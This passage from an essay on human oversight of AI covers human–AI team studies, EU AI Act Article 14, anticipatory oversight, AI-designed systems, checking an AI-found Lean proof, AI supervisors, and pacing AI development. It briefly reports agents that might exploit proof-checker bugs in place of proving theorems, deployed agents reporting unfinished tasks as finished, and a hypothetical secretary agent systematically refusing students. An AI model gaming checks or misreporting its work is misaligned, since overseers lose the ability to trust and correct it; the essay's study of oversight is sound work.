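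People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

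Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the division with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred. With the birds, they corrected far more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, the prospects for oversight are poor, because people will increasingly supervise systems that outperform them.

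These results do not settle whether oversight is worthwhile, because the experiments measured performance and an overseer may have reasons that those measures leave out. A judge who refuses to rely on a risk score that the defendant cannot contest might predict reoffending less accurately, but she is exercising control over the decision. Where the law forbids full automation, the relevant comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and people usually did better with AI.

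The experiments may also have underestimated people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without telling them whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, so participants in the rest had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

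Feedback seems to matter most when the AI also explains itself. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). In studies with both, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30). That estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues stress that the finding is only a correlation, since none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. It still qualifies the earlier conclusion of Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations make no significant difference.

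Many real overseers get no better feedback than the participants did. A recruiter who accepts an AI system's advice to reject an applicant almost never finds out how the applicant would have done in the job. An employer could partly fix this by interviewing a random sample of the people the system would reject.

The order in which the person and the machine work may matter too. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines made different errors, which cancelled each other out. Errors can cancel only if the parties don't copy each other. A doctor's diagnosis is independent if she writes it down before she sees the computer's. If she sees the computer's first,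 automation bias may lead her to repeat its mistake.

Some evidence also favours supervising agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems that let a person review and steer an agent as it works, and reports that they performed better than fully autonomous ones. This may be another case in which people do well because they have information that the machine lacks, such as preferences and context.

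It is unclear how far any of this applies to ordinary workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. An hour-long experiment can't show much about someone who has supervised the same agent for a year and is likely to be less vigilant than the participants.

### What European law requires

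Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns oversight into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control, and AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

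- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers the overseer's four tasks fairly well. Its weakest item is the one on automation bias, since an overseer can be aware of the bias and still have it. The article also concerns what overseers are *able* to do, so a company could give its staff every ability on the list without ever measuring how many errors they catch. A strict regulator could still object, because the article's first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a company would struggle to show this if its overseers missed most of the faults in a test.

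For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps most if the second person does not know what the first decided. Lawmakers may waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

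None of this applies yet. The original Act would have introduced the duties for sensitive uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, provided the system's design did not change significantly.

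### The arithmetic of checking everything

The obvious way to oversee an agent is to approve each of its actions. If an agent takes 320 actions in an eight-hour day and its overseer spends 30 seconds on each, the approvals take her 2 hours 40 minutes.

Suppose also that 5 per cent of the actions are mistaken and that she catches three-quarters of the mistakes. These rates are invented, but the method works for any others:

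missed mistakes = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The agent makes 16 mistakes a day. She catches 12 and misses 4, or 20 in a working week. If she spent only 10 seconds on each action, she would finish in 53 minutes, but if she then caught only half the mistakes, she would miss 8 a day.

A better agent might help less than one would expect. If its error rate fell to 1 per cent, it would make about 3 mistakes a day, and at her old detection rate she would miss fewer than one. But her attention might suffer, because 99 of every 100 actions she looked at would be fine. If she caught only a quarter of the mistakes, she would miss 2.4 a day. The agent would make a fifth as many mistakes as before, but the number she missed would fall by less than half.

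The calculation also assumes that each mistake is visible in a single action. When the secretary agent kept refusing students, the mistake was visible only in the pattern, because each refusal had a decent reason. The agent's owner could have spent ten minutes on each refusal and still approved them all, giving her a detection rate of zero for the pattern.

### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do most of her work before and after the agent acts, an approach they call *anticipatory oversight*. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of what the supervisor of an automated system does: she plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and it takes the most effort as an agent does more, so Baum and colleagues have the overseer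 concentrate on planning, teaching and learning.

The overseer first writes down what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. The head of the research group might write something like this for her secretary agent:

- **Purposes:** answer routine mail within a day, and keep enough time free for supervising students.
- **Limits:** never send an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the group.
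- **Considerations:** students often write at short notice, so short notice is not a reason to refuse them.
- **Triggers for human review:** ask her before refusing the same student twice, or whenever a request does not fit any of the above.

The agent then works without asking her to approve each action, unless a trigger brings her in. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She doesn't need to get everything right at the start, and Baum and colleagues think she couldn't, because people discover some of their commitments only when they see them violated. For example, her first agenda might have told the agent to decline low-priority requests. At the end of the week she finds that it refused 20 people, 14 of them students. She realises that she had always meant students to come first but had never written it down. She adds this to the agenda and checks the same figures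 again the next Friday.

Baum and colleagues would have the overseer inspect at several intervals. She might look over the agent's work at the end of each day, review longer-term patterns every few months, and rewrite the agenda when her own job changes. Inspection also shows her where the agent had to choose between considerations she had not ranked, and it gives other people a chance to object.

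This could take less time than approving everything. If 5 per cent of the 320 daily actions triggered a three-minute review, she would spend 48 minutes on reviews. Half an hour of inspection would bring the total to 1 hour 18 minutes, about half of what she spent before, and each case that reached her would get six times the attention. The saving is worth having only if the triggers pick out the right cases, and an agent that fails to recognise a delicate request will not ask her about it.

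### Whether this is an illusion of control

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the agenda and the inspection records could create an appearance of control without the substance. For example, a university might require an agenda and a monthly inspection report from everyone who uses an agent. Busy staff would copy the agenda from a template and sign the reports unread, and the university would still have a full set of documents to show a regulator. Green similarly argues that existing oversight policies give a false sense of security and help agencies adopt faulty algorithms.

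Baum and colleagues reply that their scheme makes the illusion easier to detect, because an agenda that gives reasons looks different from a list of ticked boxes, as does an inspection that examines patterns from one that only keeps records. The overseer also has to answer for harm within her role, even if her paperwork is complete. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

The reply helps only if somebody checks. But the tracking condition suggests a test that is harder to fake. If the agent follows the agenda, its behaviour should change when the agenda does. The head of the group could give the agent a copy of last month's inbox in a test environment, change the agenda to put journalists ahead of students, and count the refusals. If the agent refused the same people as before, the agenda would not be controlling its refusals. An employer could also test the inspector by planting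 known faults in the records and counting how many she found. This would measure her detection rate directly, which is better than relying on her confidence.

A more serious difficulty is that inspection comes after the harm. The head of the group can apologise to the students and offer them new appointments, but she can't recall a manuscript. Inspection therefore suits mistakes she can put right. For the others, she has to rely on limits the software enforces or approve the action beforehand. Baum and colleagues accept this division and present anticipatory oversight as an addition to ordinary supervision.

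Inspection can also fail as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people examined plenty of evidence but not the evidence that mattered. At 320 actions a day, a week's log has 1,600 entries, and reading them in order might never reveal what happened to the students. A count of refusals by type of correspondent would show it at once. The overseer can use the considerations in the agenda to decide which counts to make. If she has left one out, she may have to learn about it from the people it affects. Baum and colleagues note that those people need a recognised right to object and the resources to use it, and software can't supply either.

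The agent may also be unable to do its part. Baum and colleagues cite work by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models handle neatly packaged moral problems well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation when there is a lot of irrelevant detail, as there is in an inbox. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tested deployed agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as finished. An overseer who checks only the agent's own account of its week could therefore approve work that was not done as described.

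Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents do not seem to meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. They argue that if high-risk uses require such oversight, organisations should postpone those uses until agents meet the conditions. They leave open whether Article 14 already forbids these uses, because the oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

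Green makes a similar demand, based on the evidence on government algorithms. Before an agency adopts one, it should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review its case. Under either proposal, the organisation that wants to use the system has to show that its overseers can control it. A hospital would have to produce this evidence before letting an agent adjust patients' drug doses, but the head of a research group might reasonably try a secretary agent without it and correct the agent as she goes, since most of its mistakes are easy to fix.

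## Control over technology that AI itself designs

An AI agent can also make another system, which then has its own effects. Suppose the manager of a water company asks an agent to design a controller for its pumps. She wants to save electricity without letting the pressure drop in districts on high ground. The agent writes the controller and the company installs it, after which it turns each pump on and off. The manager directed the agent and the agent shaped the controller, but that may not mean she controls the pumps.

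Tracking requires that behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Here, the agent has to respond to the manager's reasons, and the controller has to respond to the settings the agent gives it. Tracking may fail even if each of these links seems sound. Suppose the manager learns that a hospital on the hill needs steady pressure at night, and the agent correctly turns this into a much higher minimum for one district. The controller has only ever coped with small changes in its settings, so after this large one the pumps carry on much as before. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis pointed out that claims about what would happen cannot always be chained together. "If A, then B would happen" and "if B, then C would happen" can both be true when "if A, then C would happen" is false.

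This problem gets worse over time, because the controller reflects the reasons the manager had on the day the agent wrote it. If she changes her mind a year later, the pumps won't respond unless the controller has a setting for her new concern or somebody redesigns it.

The tracing condition requires someone who understands, or could understand, both the system and their own responsibility for it. For an ordinary controller, that person would often be the engineer who designed it. Here an AI agent designed the controller, and because the agent cannot deserve blame, responsibility must be traced to the manager. She may know the agent well and accept responsibility for using it, but she has never examined how the controller works. She still meets the condition if she could hire an engineer to study the controller for a week and explain its limits to her. If no engineer could make sense of it,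 she does not meet the condition, however conscientious she is.

### Ten steps, and what checking adds

Suppose a chain has ten design steps, and each keeps the original intention with probability 0.95. This rate is invented. The probability that all ten keep it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In about two chains out of five, the last system would not do what the person at the top wanted, even though each step looks dependable on its own.

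This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If one AI model carries out all ten, a single misunderstanding might make every step fail or none, in which case the chance of success would be close to 0.95. If no two steps ever failed in the same chain, it would be 0.50. The calculation also assumes that an intention is either kept or lost, when it may fade gradually, and that nobody corrects errors.

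If a person checks each step, catching and repairing a share *c* of the failures, each step keeps the intention with probability 0.95 + 0.05*c*.

| Share of failures caught | One step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.975 | 0.78 |
| Four-fifths | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.995 | 0.95 |

Even mediocre checking helps a good deal. But later designs will probably be harder to check than early ones. If she catches four-fifths of the failures in the first five steps and none after that, the figure drops to 0.74. An AI checker may help less than its test scores suggest, because a checker built on the same model as the designer could overlook the mistakes the designer makes.

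### A proof that nobody has read

Checking works best where there is an exact standard, as in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how far the number of primes below a given limit can differ from mathematicians' estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such a "formal" proof is exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

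A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. As Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out, they had confirmed four things:

- The statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is the same as Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

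Experts had to vet the statement themselves, because a computer can confirm that a proof reaches its stated conclusion but not that the conclusion is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Less innocent-looking mismatches are common. OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

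The programs that check proofs can also be wrong. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in these programs during 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, as a precaution. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

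With these safeguards, it matters little how the proof was produced or who ran the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a set of checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so one AI product helped to check another's work. But the verdict came from separate programs that anyone can rerun. If mathematicians trust a short statement, which they can read, and a few checkers, which they can test, they can accept the result without following any of the 17 million lines, and a chain of a thousand steps would be no more worrying than a chain of ten.

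### Checking and understanding

Accepting the result is different from understanding it. Alpöge released no explanatory paper. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it ran to about 60,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and does not yet prove any of them outright.

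The mathematician Artan Sheshmani said in an interview for Beijing Daily's *167年难题迎来形式化验证 人类能否真正读懂它* (2026) that anyone who knows a theorem is true can use it, but that trying its method on an unsolved problem requires understanding why it is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving a Millennium Prize Problem, also distinguishes correctness from understanding. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the principles behind the prize rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

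Control depends more on understanding with machines than with theorems, because a theorem stays true whatever happens, while a machine can stop working when conditions change. For example, a pump controller that passed every test in July may fail in a January freeze, and only someone who knows why it worked in July can say whether it will.

Most technologies also lack an exact standard to check against. An engineer could prove that, in a mathematical model of the pipes, the controller never lets the pressure fall below two bars. But the model might omit a replacement pipe. The proof also would not show whether two bars is enough for the hospital, or whether it is fair that the poorest district gets the least. Drugs, bridges and school timetables raise similar problems. People discover part of what they want from such things by using them, so they cannot specify it all in advance.

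The difficulty is greatest when an AI designs another AI. It is reasonable to require that a model be honest and do what its users mean, but nobody knows how to state that requirement so that a computer could prove the model meets it. Developers have to test samples of the model's behaviour and infer the rest.

Exact standards can still cover parts of a design. Breitner's checker is itself a piece of technology whose most important property has been proven, and the water company could enforce a proven limit on how fast any pump turns. The manager would then need judgement only for what the proofs don't cover. But even in mathematics, the human share of the work can grow. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the statement alone depends on about 5,600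 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the most exceptional groups.

### Good's argument about machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case of a design chain in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

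Good's argument establishes less about speed than he thought. A machine could outdo every individual engineer without outdoing the thousands of people and the factories that produced it. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the one before, or require more computing power than anyone has. These are reasons to expect slower improvement, but they don't show that it would stop.

Good's condition requires the machine to explain correctly to people how to control it. They might not understand the machine, and they would have to judge its advice without being clever enough to work it out for themselves. The first machine would have to be docile and also know how to make its successor docile, and that successor the next, so docility would have to be preserved through the same kind of chain as the manager's wish for steady pressure.

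Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a process like Good's "full" recursive self-improvement when it runs "without any human intervention and understanding". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

The best public figures on AI's role in AI research come from OpenAI. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' account of it, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours,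 up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs.

OpenAI wrote in its September report that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers are therefore not at the top of a chain of ten unsupervised steps. But the share of longer tasks that agents finish alone more than doubled in seven months, and the work agents do best, watching training runs, is a form of supervision. The September success rates also came from an AI classifier that judged whether the other agents had succeeded.

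### When the supervisor is also an AI

If people can't check an AI's designs, they could have a second AI check them and report back. Whether that would still be human control depends on what people can find out without the second AI.

One argument for the idea is that people already exercise control through institutions they do not fully understand. A health minister cannot judge for herself whether a vaccine is safe, so she relies on a regulator, whose staff rely on statisticians and laboratories. Nobody concludes that she has lost control of vaccine policy, and demanding that she understand every assay would make government impossible. If an AI supervisor were more accurate than the regulator's staff, it seems odd to say that using it would give her less control.

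However, the minister has ways to find out if her regulator is wrong. She can commission a second opinion from people trained elsewhere, journalists can talk to unhappy staff, and over the years hospitals will count how many people fall ill. Each part of the regulator's work also has someone who understands it, even if nobody understands all of it. An AI supervisor might have none of these safeguards. When it approves a faulty design, the people above it receive the same message as when it approves a sound one. A third AI could check the supervisor, but then somebody would have to know when the third AI was wrong.

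For the Riemann proof, this regress ended because people could test the checkers and prove one of them correct. Without an exact standard, people can end it only by settling some cases themselves. Suppose engineers randomly pick 100 designs that the supervisor approved, study each until they are certain whether it is faulty, and find no faults. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of its approvals are mistaken, because if 3 per cent were mistaken, a sample of 100 would contain no faults less than one time in twenty. The minister can defend relying on a supervisor with that record, provided she could also manage without it.

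The method works only as long as engineers can recognise a fault by examining a design carefully enough. Once designs become too difficult for that, finding no faults in the sample no longer shows that the designs are sound. People would still have the authority to replace the supervisor, and perhaps the ability to switch it off, but they would not know when to do so. They would then have control only in name, and it would be hard to notice when this happened.

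### Slowing down

One way to avoid passing that point is to build more slowly. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities to give risk prevention time to keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same month, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

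Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. No incident had prompted the delay, and according to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend.

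Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the group's model somewhat underestimates the effect. The delay held up one training run while other research continued. The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, so the delay could be far more valuable than it suggests if Anthropic used the six weeks to secure the model properly.

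*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the capability–control gap as the difference between how capable AI is at a given time and society's capacity at that time to understand, monitor and interrupt it. Nobody can calculate the gap because neither quantity has an agreed unit, but it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Even a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Slowing work on capability and control equally would therefore gain little, and a pause in capability work helps most if work on control continues.

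A partial slowdown may also have less effect than companies intend, because computing power freed from one model can go to others. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but OpenAI reports that about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. This is one week at one company, but one would expect companies to reassign expensive chips rather than leave them idle.

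A more promising proposal is to wait before using each new model to build the next. Anthropic will experiment with a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve its successors. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. This adds a check at every step from one model to the next, whereas the six-week delay affects only one step. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait after every model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland's estimates rise to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

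Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation of models absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous system. The waits would then add up to only 84 days. Lifland supports waiting periods but would rather pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown lasting years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

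Much of this disagreement depends on how long people need to learn to check what they have made. Two weeks might be enough to test a model for faults that its developers already know how to look for, but it is unlikely to be enough to understand a new kind of design. On 4 December, 14 days after Alpöge released his proof, mathematicians already knew that it was correct, but the Clay Mathematics Institute still expected understanding it to be arduous for people.

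## How tools reshape the societies that make them

Slowing down helps only if a society can still change course in the time it gains. Several twentieth-century thinkers doubted that modern societies could do this, though most were thinking of power stations, factories and cars. They worried that people might adjust their purposes to suit their tools, that a technology might become too hard to change before anyone knew its effects, or that people might gain the power to do things whose consequences they could not foresee.

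Critics often call these thinkers technological determinists. Andrew Feenberg, the American philosopher who wrote *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), divides determinism into two claims: that technology develops along a fixed path, and that societies must adapt to each new stage. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. For instance, perhaps every industrial society would eventually have invented the car, but they did not all have to build suburbs that depend on it.

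### When means set the ends

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger agrees with the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, but considers it incomplete. On this view, controlling technology is a matter of using it properly. Heidegger argues that modern technology also shapes how the people who live with it see the world.

One of Heidegger's examples is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The old wooden bridge joined the river's banks and left the river much as it was. Once engineers have dammed the river for power, people regard it as a supplier of water pressure. He argues that even when people visit the river for its beauty, the holiday industry has put it on call for tour groups. He calls anything that people regard as stock awaiting use *standing-reserve*, and he calls the way of seeing everything as stock *enframing*. This way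 of seeing can extend to people, as in the phrase "human resources".

His case against relying on mastery runs roughly as follows:

1. People choose their ends from among the things that seem to them worth pursuing.
2. In a technological age, things appear to them mainly as resources to extract, store and distribute.
3. Nobody chose this way of seeing, and nobody can drop it just by deciding to.
4. So when people try to master technology as a tool, they pursue ends that the technological way of seeing has already shaped.

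Heidegger therefore distrusts the demand for control itself, which he says becomes "all the more urgent the more technology threatens to slip from human control". If a dam harms a river, for example, officials may treat the harm as a problem of water allocation and manage the river even more closely. But he is not a strict determinist, since he denies that enframing is a fate that compels anyone. He hopes reflection and art might open another way of seeing, although he offers no programme for achieving this.

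The Elwha River in Washington State offers some evidence against Heidegger's theory. Two hydroelectric dams, completed in 1913 and 1927, cut off the river's salmon from most of their spawning grounds. The Lower Elwha Klallam Tribe campaigned against the dams, and the American government removed both between 2011 and 2014. A follower of Heidegger could reply that officials freed the river to restore its fish stocks, so they still saw it as a resource. But if damming a river and freeing it both count as seeing it as a resource, it is hard to know what would be evidence against the theory.

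The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul made a more testable claim. In *The Technological Society*, he used "technique" to mean every methodical procedure for getting results efficiently, including office routines and advertising as well as machines. He thought technique in effect selects itself. He called the human being "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques", in a passage the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). A power company that must always buy the most efficient turbine only has to read the test results, which Ellul points out a machine could do. The theologian Romano Guardini had related worries, which later contributed to the Catholic idea of the technocratic paradigm.

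The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* defends Ellul against the charge of doomsaying. It takes his central question to be whether people can truly deliberate about the future when the choice seems rigged in favour of technical advance.

Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding what to count. The Elwha dams' electricity counted as cheap as long as nobody included the loss of salmon in its cost. Feenberg calls the social choices that engineers build into their standards the "technical code". His example is the boilers of American steamboats, which exploded and killed thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Owners resisted safety rules because safer boilers cost more. After Congress imposed strict rules in 1852, engineers designed to the new standard, and today hardly anyone thinks of a safe boiler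 as inefficient.

If values enter through design, citizens can try to change the design. In the 1980s the French telephone service gave households a small terminal called Minitel for looking up information. Users began sending each other messages, and the service became largely a means of conversation. Feenberg uses the case to reject what he calls the dilemma of development, the belief that a society has to choose between prosperity and freedom because modern industry is too large and technical for ordinary people to control. Minitel's users changed a national system without understanding its engineering, but their task was easy because no powerful group stood to lose much from a popular messaging service.

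### How people come to want what the system supplies

Winner would accept that people can decide what to count, but he thinks large technical systems discourage them from doing so. He calls the result *reverse adaptation*, meaning that people adjust their ends to fit the available means. In one of his examples, schools were starting to teach whatever a multiple-choice exam could measure, even though the exam's purpose was to check what students had learned. A computer can score only the squares a student marks on a sheet, and an official of an American testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the exam did not require it.

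Reverse adaptation happens partly because people carry habits over from work into the rest of life. Winner describes speed-reading courses that treat a book as information to absorb at the maximum rate, although slow reading is often better for thinking. It also happens because organisations encourage it, for reasons he sets out at length:

1. Large technical systems cost a great deal and depend on many other systems, so the organisations that run them have to plan.
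2. A plan works only if its makers can control, or at least predict, whatever might upset it.
3. An independent public, free to change its mind about what it wants, might upset it.
4. So these organisations have a reason to influence the very purposes they are supposed to serve.

They often have the means as well. Winner describes how they control their markets, influence the politicians and regulators meant to supervise them, look for new missions when the old ones run out, stimulate the needs they supply, and announce crises that call for expansion. The power companies of the 1970s did the last two at once, spending millions to advertise appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

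Selling more electric heaters would have seemed prudent to a manager with a half-built power station to pay for, so nobody at such a company need have been cynical. Customers usually encounter a technology only at the end, when they enjoy its products, and have no say in its goals or design. Winner remarks that he votes for his power company's entire network every time he switches on his electric typewriter.

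He argues that the relation between technology and the people who direct it is less simple than people assume, not that no one is in control. He also grants that the five patterns are not universal, and one of his own examples shows their limits. He lists the American supersonic airliner among the projects that aircraft firms and their home cities depended on. Yet Congress cut off its funding in 1971 after a campaign against its noise, pollution and cost. The firms' need for contracts gave them a strong motive to lobby, but didn't guarantee that they would succeed.

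The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek objects that talk of means corrupting ends suggests people once had purposes untouched by tools, which he thinks they never did. His example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which lets parents see the fetus as a separate individual and as a possible patient. If the scan shows a raised risk of Down's syndrome, they may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and even declining the scan becomes a decision. The scan changes their responsibilities, and there is no earlier, purely human set of wishes against which to judge the change. Verbeek also faults Heidegger for treating all modern technologies alike, when an ultrasound scanner and a dam change people's lives in different ways.

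Winner anticipated part of this. He accepts that needs always depend to some extent on what a society has to offer, but he thinks the deliberate, well-planned stimulation of needs has gone further than in any earlier period. Both can be true. Parents can't return to a state in which no technology shapes what they want, but they can still object if a clinic advertises scans mainly to keep its machine busy. Their complaint would be about who is shaping their wishes and for whose benefit. The newer idea of gradual disempowerment raises a further possibility, that institutions may stop depending on people at all.

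### When tools become fixed before anyone knows their effects

Winner's organisations resist change because it threatens their interests. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that control would be difficult even if everyone meant well. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His argument has a simple form:

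1. Early in a technology's life people can easily change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so.
2. Later they know about the harms, but other technologies, businesses and habits have come to depend on it.
3. So people can seldom control a technology both easily and with good knowledge of what it does.

Leaded petrol seems to fit this pattern well. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its engines "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, discovered that a lead compound prevented it. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Scientists from outside the industry did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies held hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. At the peak, American cars put at least 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each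 year. Researchers now know that lead can permanently harm children's brains, and they have found no safe level.

But the history Needleman and Gee tell in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* also casts doubt on the first premise. In 1922, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about lead dust on busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. In 1925, at a conference that lasted less than seven hours, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government became aware of the danger, which is the dilemma Collingridge described 55 years later.

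After the conference, a government committee examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers over seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged further research. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next 40 years General Motors and the makers of the additive funded and ran every study of it.

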